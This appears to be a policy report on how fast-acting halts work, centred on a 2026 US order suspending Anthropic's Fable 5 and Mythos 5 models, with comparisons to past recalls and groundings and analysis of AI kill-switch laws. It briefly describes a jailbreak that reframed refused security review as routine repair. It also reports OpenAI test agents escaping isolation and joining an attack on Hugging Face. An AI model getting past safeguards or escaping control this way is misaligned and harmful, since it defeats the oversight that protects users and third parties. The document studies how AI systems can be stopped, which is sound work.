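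The block worked by location, so people could get around it with software that disguises where they are. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italians used such software more during the ban. In the first draft of their study, the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. In a later version, which covered more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, the ban made no significant difference to overall output. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks, and these effects may have offset each other.

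On 24 October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permits that let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, run cars without a driver, after one of its taxis injured a woman in San Francisco. On 2 October a hit-and-run driver had knocked her into the path of the driverless taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The department judged the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, saying the company had not shown officials the video of the dragging.

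The order applied only in California, but two days later Cruise paused driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled the software in its 950 cars. The company struggled to regain trust and never again carried paying passengers without a driver. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

### The Amazon report

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and block those that look like hacking. A technique for getting past such safeguards is called a jailbreak.

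Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, tested Fable 5 in its first days and reported a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, appears to be the only outside expert who has read their report, which Anthropic showed her. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used code with known flaws and code in which they had planted new ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when they presented the work as ordinary repair. After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

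According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the report reached the government almost by accident. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the problem. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

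Officials were already uneasy about Anthropic. It had given them a list of 111 organisations due to get access to an earlier Mythos model, then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off that company's access, but Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened export controls over the matter a couple of weeks before Fable's troubles. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for such controls before Fable came out. Amazon's report therefore triggered a measure that some officials already wanted.

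### How one letter cut off everyone

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic | Released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon | Told the Treasury secretary about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | Federal officials | Gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, by the company's account |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Commerce Department | Barred foreign nationals from both models |
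| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic | Finished cutting off all users |
| 26 June | Commerce Department | Allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce Department | Lifted the order |
| 1 July | Anthropic | Restored Fable 5 worldwide |

The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

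Officials may have wanted a complete shutdown from the start, since they had spent part of the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they were trying to block Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans, and knew that the company could comply only by shutting it off. If so, the Commerce Department used a power over foreigners to get a shutdown it had no clear power to order, much as the FAA apparently used its control of El Paso's airspace to put pressure on the Army.

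Access was cut off less than five hours after the letter arrived because only Anthropic had to act. Customers used Fable 5 through Anthropic's own services or those of its cloud partners, and no one else had a copy to run. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also warned of criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic complied while publicly disputing the decision.

This is good evidence that a government can stop a hosted model in an evening if the developer obeys, but it is no evidence that a government could stop every model with similar abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept running throughout. Krikorian points out in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, released strong coding models around the same week for anyone to download. A letter to a developer would also do little about a system that had already escaped the developer's control, as OpenAI's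 agents did during a test in July.

### Export control by letter

The Commerce Department has not published the order or stated its legal basis. It most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a law professor's analysis published three days later. Those rules would have worked as follows:

1. The regulations cover technical information as well as physical goods.
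2. Giving controlled information to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.
3. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence from that moment on, with no public consultation.

The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

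The weak point is that using a model over the internet may not count as an export. The model's weights stay on the company's servers, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it. The government could argue that some of a model's answers are controlled information, for instance if they help someone build a cyberweapon. That would justify blocking those answers, but blocking every foreign user makes sense only if the company's filters are unreliable, which the two sides disputed.

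Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with free speech protections. No court ruled on either question before the order ended.

The government had few better tools. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new models. Perez notes that the order explicitly did not authorise compulsory approval before release, so it could not support a halt. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a dedicated power to order one, came a month later.

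Amazon's report has also stayed private. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, complained that officials had published no technical finding and no threshold that the model had crossed, and had given no way to contest the decision. Outsiders had to rely on statements from two parties to the dispute in June 2026, whereas in the 737 MAX case they could at least compare the regulators' written reasons.

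### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

Giving the government's side on 13 June, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Sacks argued that a jailbreak giving access to a cyberweapon was serious by definition, and that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. According to CyberScoop, officials also reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

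This is a reasonable precaution. Nobody could determine in one afternoon how much more the technique might extract from the model. European regulators had similarly grounded the 737 MAX because they could not rule out a common cause for its two crashes.

Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed a few minor flaws. The company later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. All eight other models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic said it had deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block much harmless security work as a margin for error, and that the technique had unblocked only some of that work. It argued that the government's standard would require every leading developer to stop releasing models.

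Most of the available evidence favours Anthropic on this point, though little of it is independent. Moussouris agreed with Anthropic, but the company had chosen her to read the report. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre judged both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. However, officials cited an NSA review of Amazon's findings as proof of the danger, according to The AI Daily Brief. The comparison with weaker models shows that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing special from Fable 5, but a more determined attacker might have got further with the same approach.

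According to the newsletter, Amodei joined three calls with officials, asked for more time and information, and would not commit to taking the model down. Officials could honestly call that a refusal after hours of asking, but Anthropic could also say truthfully that it had received a 90-minute deadline and no details. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times before the release and that nobody had objected.

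Some critics of the order still think Anthropic handled the request badly. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, dismisses the alleged jailbreak entirely but says the company should have taken Fable 5 down when asked, because a government needs to be able to make such a demand and deserves some deference in an emergency. A pause of a few days would have done Anthropic little harm, since customers could use its older models. But officials had not told the company the conditions for restoring the model, so it could not know the pause would be that short.

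Some people also suspected that the export order was revenge. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection, and an official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request. This suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

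### Defenders lose a tool

More than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless. They argued that attackers could find similar abilities elsewhere, while defenders had lost one of their best tools. Krikorian reports that his colleagues on the Firefox browser had fixed 271 bugs in one release with the help of an earlier Mythos model.

He also gives figures that weaken the complaint. By late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, which had fixed 97 of them. With such a backlog, a few weeks without finding new flaws probably delayed few repairs. Losing help with writing and testing repairs may have mattered more.

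Foreign defenders waited longest to regain access, because the partial return of 26 June covered only American institutions. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its international partners. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight." A week before the order, a presidential memorandum had directed American security agencies to prevent companies from disabling AI systems that American forces relied on. When the order came, allied governments lost access to an AI system in that way. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, concluded that Washington could cut off allies' access to American AI at any time and that they would have no real recourse.

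### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington within two days, but the first round of talks ended without agreement. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no developer can build such safeguards, so requiring them before Fable 5 could return would have kept it offline indefinitely.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The list included more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had met the government's concerns.

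Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, returned first because officials could check its users by name, while for Fable they had to trust the classifiers. Officials had reopened American airspace in 2001 on the same principle.

Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 to block the technique in Amazon's report. It does so in more than 99% of cases, and users get an answer from the older Opus 4.8 instead. It also blocks harmless requests more often during everyday coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any attempted fix would make the model worse for defence, and complained in July that defenders were still being slowed down.

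The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to actively look for security risks and address them. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes giving government testers early access to its most capable models, warning officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and providing computing power for government research. Most of these commitments concern future models. The government had used a halt over one jailbreak to gain a larger role in later releases. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as an uneasy truce.

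The repair was much narrower than the original demand. Training a classifier on one technique gives little assurance against the next, just as Samsung had shown only that the new batteries lacked the known fault when it exchanged its first Note 7s. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for rating them by how much each adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale would not have settled the dispute in June, but it would have given the two sides more definite criteria for judging whether a jailbreak was "serious".

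### Did customers leave?

The best data on customers come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) compares each company's share of OpenRouter's traffic during June.

| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
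| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The analysis concludes that Z.ai, a Chinese company, took most of the share that Anthropic lost. But Z.ai launched its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June at a tenth of Fable's price, and would have gained users anyway. Google, which faced no order, lost about 16% of its share between the second and fourth weeks, compared with 15% for Anthropic. Total traffic was growing, so Anthropic handled roughly a fifth more traffic in the last week of June than in the week before it released Fable 5. Chinese models had made up at least 30% of business use on OpenRouter every week since early February, according to Forkast.

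Developers on OpenRouter can also switch models more easily than most customers, so these figures probably overstate any wider movement. Most of the programmers Hua tracked went back to Opus 4.8. In July, Willison (2026) thought OpenAI was winning users because of uncertainty over access to Fable, but he was referring to uncertainty about whether Anthropic would keep the model in its subscription plans.

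The halt did no obvious damage to Anthropic's revenue, which reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. That growth was slow by the company's standards, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames disappointing models, a strong rival from OpenAI and Fable's rules on keeping customer data. Anthropic had introduced those rules to help it investigate jailbreaks, so it may have lost more business to its own precautions than to the halt.

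The halt probably did little damage because customers had a good fallback and had barely begun to use Fable 5. Cutting off every Claude model, or one that businesses had used for a year, would have been far more disruptive.

Investors had more reason to worry than customers did. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) kept its central forecast of Anthropic's annual revenue for May 2027 at $93 billion. It lowered its estimate of the chance that the company would go public by then from about 88% to 78%, and its pessimistic estimate of the company's market value from $750 billion to $627 billion. After the order ended, the pessimistic estimate recovered to about $720 billion. These are one forecaster's judgements, but they are consistent with a halt that did little immediate harm but showed that another could come without warning. Anthropic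 warned in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company went public on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had predicted while the models were offline.

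## Central control points and legal authority to order a halt

In June 2026, Anthropic took two of its models offline in less than five hours in response to a letter from the US Commerce Department. It could move quickly because no other company had to act. Samsung needed almost five months to recover 97% of its American Note 7s, since nearly two million owners had to return their phones. Cases like these suggest that a fast halt needs a control point. There is weaker evidence that someone must already have the legal authority to use it.

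| Halt | Who decided | Under what power | Through which control point | Who had to comply | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airspace, 2001 | FAA air traffic managers | The FAA's general control of air traffic | Air traffic control | Pilots of about 4,500 aircraft | Two to four and a half hours |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Dozens of national regulators | Aviation safety laws | Each country's airspace | 59 operators | About three days after the second crash |
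| Hamaoka, 2011 | Chubu Electric's board, at the prime minister's request | None | The plant's owner | One company | Eight days |
| Japan's other reactors, 2011–12 | Governors and ministers, by withholding approval | Mostly custom and local agreements | Restart after a compulsory inspection | Every nuclear utility | Fourteen months |
| Tylenol capsules, 1982 | Johnson & Johnson | The company's own choice | The maker and the shops | Shops and households nationwide | Five days to announce the national recall |
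| Galaxy Note 7 in the US, 2016 | Samsung, later with the CPSC | A product recall, plus hazardous-materials law for the aircraft ban | Software updates and mobile networks | Owners of 1.9 million phones | Almost five months to recover 97% |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | The data protection authority | Data protection law | OpenAI's servers | One company | About a day |
| Cruise taxis, 2023 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles | Its power over driverless permits | The company's permits | One company | Two days to a nationwide pause |
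| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Commerce Department | Probably export controls | Anthropic's servers | One company | Under five hours |

### Does a fast halt need both?

Every halt in the table that took about a day or less went through one organisation that could reach all the units. The number of people who had to act mattered less. Thousands of pilots landed within hours because most were already talking to a controller, whereas Samsung had to persuade phone owners one at a time.

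The 737 MAX had many smaller control points. Each government controlled its own airspace, so the halt spread as quickly as regulators decided to order it.

Standing authority is a looser requirement, because none of the officials behind the three fastest halts used a power written for the purpose. The managers in Herndon relied on their everyday control of traffic, while the formal plan for closing the airspace lay forgotten in an archive. Italy's regulator used its power over personal data. The Commerce Department probably used export rules, which may not cover access to a model over the internet. In each case, the official had some power that could be stretched to cover a halt, and the people at the control point obeyed.

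A halt can happen by consent even when no one has the legal authority to order it. Japan's prime minister had no power to close the Hamaoka nuclear plant, but Chubu Electric agreed to shut it down within three days of his request. Johnson & Johnson recalled Tylenol in 1982, although the FDA could not order a drug recall at the time. Japan's governors had no legally binding veto over reactor restarts, yet they helped keep reactors off for years by withholding their agreement. But companies consented when they could afford to stop or when refusing would have looked terrible, and they chose when to do it.

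These examples also make consent look more reliable than it is, because when a company refuses an official's request to stop, there is usually no shutdown to list. The best evidence of what happens after a refusal comes from 12 June 2026, when Anthropic kept its models online after officials asked it to withdraw them, but complied within hours of receiving a legal order. The company and its servers were the same all day, so the order, with its threat of penalties, almost certainly made the difference.

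A halt within hours therefore seems to require a control point and someone there who will obey the order. A government can't assume in advance that others will consent, particularly a company that earns billions from the model the government wants to stop.

### What each AI control point would stop

Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks by using software tools. Barnett and colleagues, the MIRI researchers, look further back, at the data centres, chips and factories that AI depends on. Together the two lists give these options:

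| Control point | What a halt there would stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | All access to a hosted model | Downloaded copies, other companies' models and actions already under way |
| A cloud provider | Whatever runs on its machines | Programs that their owners restart with another provider |
| A data centre | All AI work in the building, including training | Work in other data centres and on personal computers |
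| Chips with a built-in lock | Any chip whose permission to run has expired | Chips made without the lock |
| Chip factories | The supply of new AI chips | Every chip already sold |
| The power supply | All machines that depend on it | Machines elsewhere, and the effects of earlier actions |

An AI agent is harder to stop than a chatbot because its parts are usually in different places. The model that makes the decisions runs on one company's servers, and the program that carries them out often runs on another's. The program may still carry out instructions it has already received after the developer stops the model, and someone can restart it elsewhere if the cloud provider shuts it down. Neither step reverses payments the agent has already made or recalls emails it has already sent.

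Sometimes the useful control point is one that nobody had listed. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a security test with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents managed to communicate through a shared store of software components, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the attack with its own defences, without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents four days later. Until then, a government order to the developer would have been useless because nobody knew which developer was responsible.

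In 2025, Barnett and colleagues made a preliminary assessment of how ready the technology is for each kind of control. They give a "high" grade to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and restricting work at the level of a whole data centre, meaning that no technical obstacle remains. Gathering AI chips into a small number of registered data centres gets a "medium", while controls built into the chips and controls on personal computers get a "low". The grades cover only the engineering, so shutting down chip factories in a way that other countries can verify also gets a "high", even though persuading governments to do it would be extraordinarily hard.

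Proposals for chip locks would require a chip to get regular permission from its manufacturer or a regulator to keep working. Perez points out that this reverses the usual default, because AI work would stop unless someone renewed the permission. Japan's reactor inspections had the same effect, since officials could keep a reactor off by doing nothing. But a dispute or technical failure at the office issuing permissions could stop chips that nobody meant to stop.

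Closing the chip factories would be a slower way to halt AI. Only a few dozen factories make the most advanced chips, and rival countries could check fairly easily that they were idle. But existing chips would keep working, so the later the shutdown, the more chips would remain in use. Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

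The publisher of an open-weight model is the simplest control point, but only before release. Limiting the release of dangerous models is rated "high" for readiness, while making models that run only on particular hardware is rated "low".

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Somebody acted in every shutdown in the table. Perez tried to find out how often that happens by studying the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He started with 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 and used 80 of them to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then each classified the other 1,400 independently. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

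In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it. In 2016, for example, a security robot hit a small child in a California shopping mall and then continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the study records no stop.

When a system was stopped, an institution was usually responsible. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms and cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Automatic cut-offs inside the system, the nearest thing to a literal kill switch, accounted for only 32 stops. The database includes the 737 MAX crashes, so the FAA's grounding is among the agency orders.

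In 632 of the cases without a stop, Perez judged that a stop had been possible but that something was missing. He called the gap legal if the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to require their use, and technical if nobody had yet built the means.

| Type of harm | Legal gap | Technical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
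| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| All | 506 | 126 |

The overall figures suggest that the main problem is a lack of authority to order a halt. COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, is a typical case. Courts could have stopped using it, but no institution was responsible for suspending it when evidence of racial bias emerged. For systems that act with little supervision, however, 30 of the 35 gaps were technical.

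Perez acknowledges that the headline figure depends heavily on one coding rule. The rule treats fabricated images and videos spread through online platforms as legal gaps, because what was mainly missing was a duty to remove them. Both language models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those cases were counted as technical, the legal share would fall from 80% to about 41%.

The classifications are uncertain in other ways. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez settled some disagreements himself and the rest by rules he had set beforehand, which decided doubtful cases against his own argument. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed and changed five. The finding that 80% of incidents had no stop looks more reliable, since it barely changes when the analysis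 uses only the cases that both models coded identically. However, the incidents come from a catalogue of harms, which will naturally contain few successful stops.

Most of these incidents are also unlike a mass shutdown, because removing one fake video or suspending one scoring program doesn't require halting a model everywhere. Only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents, the autonomous systems closest to today's AI agents. That is far too few to show whether law or engineering would be the bigger obstacle to stopping an agent now.

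### What existing laws provide

Perez also examined forty AI laws, standards and company policies, seven of which contain a binding requirement about stopping. Only three of the seven target a system while it is running: the European Union's AI Act, an older Korean law on information technology and Vietnam's AI law. The others mostly suspend a service or make a company correct a violation. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published policies on when they would delay developing or releasing a model, but none provides for halting a model already in use.

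The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or lending, to have a stop button or something similar. An organisation using such a system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. No public authority can press the button itself, but national authorities can order a recall, which may include disabling the system. They normally give the company up to 15 working days to act first. Separately, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

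Korea has a power that looks better suited to an emergency. The head of any central government agency can ask a company to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent death or injury, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the law puts no agency in charge, and the minister responsible can only recommend that companies build a shutdown mechanism. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation after an investigation, but that process is likely to be too slow in an emergency.

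China's binding rules mostly cover content and consumer services. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a company that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators can suspend the service if the company refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious. Its 2026 rules on humanlike chatbots also require a company to limit or stop its service when it discovers a major security threat.

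Chinese officials are also planning for larger emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September sort incidents into four severity levels and set out how companies should respond. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current regulation still deals mainly with content and security problems, and they want developers to commit in advance to safety measures that take effect when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

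Perez judges that Vietnam divides the responsibilities most clearly. After a serious incident, the company must fix, suspend or recall the system, and a state agency can also require a suspension. American states have mostly required only reporting. California and New York require developers to report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, but neither state's law lets the office that receives the report halt the model.

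None of the forty texts covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips or the power supply, so the legal powers apply mainly to the companies that supply or use AI. Those powers are adequate for halting a hosted model whose owner cooperates, but they help little once copies of the model have spread.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) has been before the U.S. House of Representatives since 23 July 2026. It would cover a system only if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company that gives away its model's weights and earns little from them would probably fall outside the bill.

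Apart from deaths and economic damage, the bill's triggers include interference with a lawful shutdown, a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism, and loss of control. An emergency order would then work as follows:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, determines that an incident has occurred, and orders a proportionate response. This could be anything from a slowdown to a full shutdown.
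2. The company preserves the model's weights and operating data, warns users where it can, and confirms that it has complied.
3. The department checks this by an audit, an inspection or other means.
4. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails.
5. The company can ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days of receiving it.

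Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting the model.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, a California Democrat, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-highest post, which should help the bill in the next Congress if it fails in this one.

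A serious objection to the bill is that it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the bill, but that attack began in one of OpenAI's own tests and involved a model the company had not released. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. Timing partly explains the mismatch. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI identified its models as the source, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

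The bill might have covered OpenAI's agents once they reached the open internet, because its definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and a company facing a shutdown would argue that its agents' behaviour fell under that term. Some exclusion for testing makes sense, since developers would be reluctant to look for dangerous behaviour if finding it could trigger an order. A narrower exclusion could cover only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

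The bill would not have covered the June halt either. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody had died and the model had not escaped control. Officials acting on such a warning would still have had to use a different legal power.

### The case against a standing power

Opponents of a standing power to halt AI can point to how officials have used their existing powers. Some people suspected that the June order was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The FAA apparently closed El Paso's airspace to put pressure on the Army. Foreign governments also worry, because many of the models their citizens use run under American control. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) says that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in US technology.

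The wording of H.R. 9917 gives this worry some basis. It defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could include much ordinary misbehaviour, so a hostile official might find grounds to act whenever they wanted to. The main protections are the requirement of a proportionate response and the right to go to court.

The other danger is false alarms, which railways have had with passenger alarms for more than a century. One British operator counted 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay. Attackers can also exploit a stop mechanism, as in 2017, when malware in an industrial plant's safety controllers caused them to shut the plant down. A national off switch for AI would be a much more attractive target. TechRepublic reports that the bill has raised concerns about how businesses would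 keep operating after a halt order.

Supporters reply that current law guarantees neither the ability to stop a dangerous system nor a fair procedure for doing so. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no law ensures companies can shut down their most powerful models when something goes wrong. The June order also weakens the argument that leaving the power out of the law prevents its abuse, since officials halted two models anyway. The order was unpublished and its legal basis was uncertain, and a dedicated law could at least have required officials to give reasons.

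Under safeguards like those Perez proposes, an order would state its reasons and the conditions for resuming service, and would expire after a short period unless officials showed a fresh need for it. The affected companies would get a prompt review. Any system that receives a stop command would have to verify the sender's identity and authority. Railways also offer a way to limit false alarms. On modern trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, who decides where to stop.

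These safeguards deal better with abuse than with honest mistakes. A review after five days comes too late to help a hospital that lost a system on the first day. H.R. 9917 requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its general rules, but an emergency order has to be proportionate only to the incident. Adding the likely harm from the shutdown to that proportionality test would be a simple improvement.

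Officials could instead have to convince a judge before acting. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates thought the draft was too weak, and Anthropic said it would rewrite a part that would override state laws. Courts have blocked sweeping halts before, as a federal judge did with a moratorium on deepwater drilling in 2010.

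A judge can act quickly, so the standard of proof is a bigger obstacle than the hearing. European regulators grounded the 737 MAX because they could not rule out a common cause, and they could hardly have proved an imminent catastrophe that day. Under Anthropic's draft, officials with similar evidence about a model would probably have to wait. H.R. 9917 has the opposite weakness, because an order could stay in force indefinitely unless the company won its appeal. The Clean Air Act's sixty-day emergency orders, which don't need court approval, offer a compromise. For AI, an order limited to a few days might be enough to contain an emergency while the government prepared its case for a judge.

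## What shutdowns cost and how decisions to restart were made

A short halt can cost far more per day than a long one but less in total. In April 2010, volcanic ash closed much of Europe's airspace for about a week. The closure cost over twenty times as much per day as the grounding of the 737 MAX, but only about a quarter as much overall.

### Costs per day and in total

| Halt | Estimated cost | Length | Cost per day | Who paid most | What the estimate leaves out |
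|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European airspace, 2010 | $4.7 billion of world output | One week | $670 million | Airlines and hotels | Lost trade, such as spoiled flowers |
| Japan's reactors, 2011–14 | 12.4 trillion yen (over $120 billion) | Four years | Over $80 million | Electricity customers | Deaths from using less heating and cooling |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–20 | $18.4 billion | Twenty months | $30 million | Boeing | Airlines' and suppliers' uncompensated losses |
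| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | $1.8 billion less spending by drilling companies | Six months, as planned | $10 million | Suppliers and rig workers | Delayed oil, and slow permits afterwards |
| Galaxy Note 7, 2016 | Over $5 billion in lost profit | Permanent | One-off cost | Samsung | Owners' time and trouble |
| Tylenol capsules, 1982 | $100 million | Over five weeks | One-off cost | Johnson & Johnson | Damage to the brand |

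These estimates measure different things, including national output, profit and spending, so only large differences between them are meaningful. They exclude the 2001 closure of American airspace, because nobody has separated its cost from that of the attacks, and the 19-day withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, because it did no obvious damage to Anthropic's revenue.

The ash figure comes from *The Economic Impacts of Air Travel Restrictions Due to Volcanic Ash*, a study that the aircraft maker Airbus commissioned from the consultancy Oxford Economics. Airlines alone lost about $1.7 billion in revenue from scheduled services, according to IATA's *The Impact of Eyjafjallajokull's Volcanic Ash Plume* (2010), a briefing from the airlines' trade association. At the peak they lost about $400 million a day.

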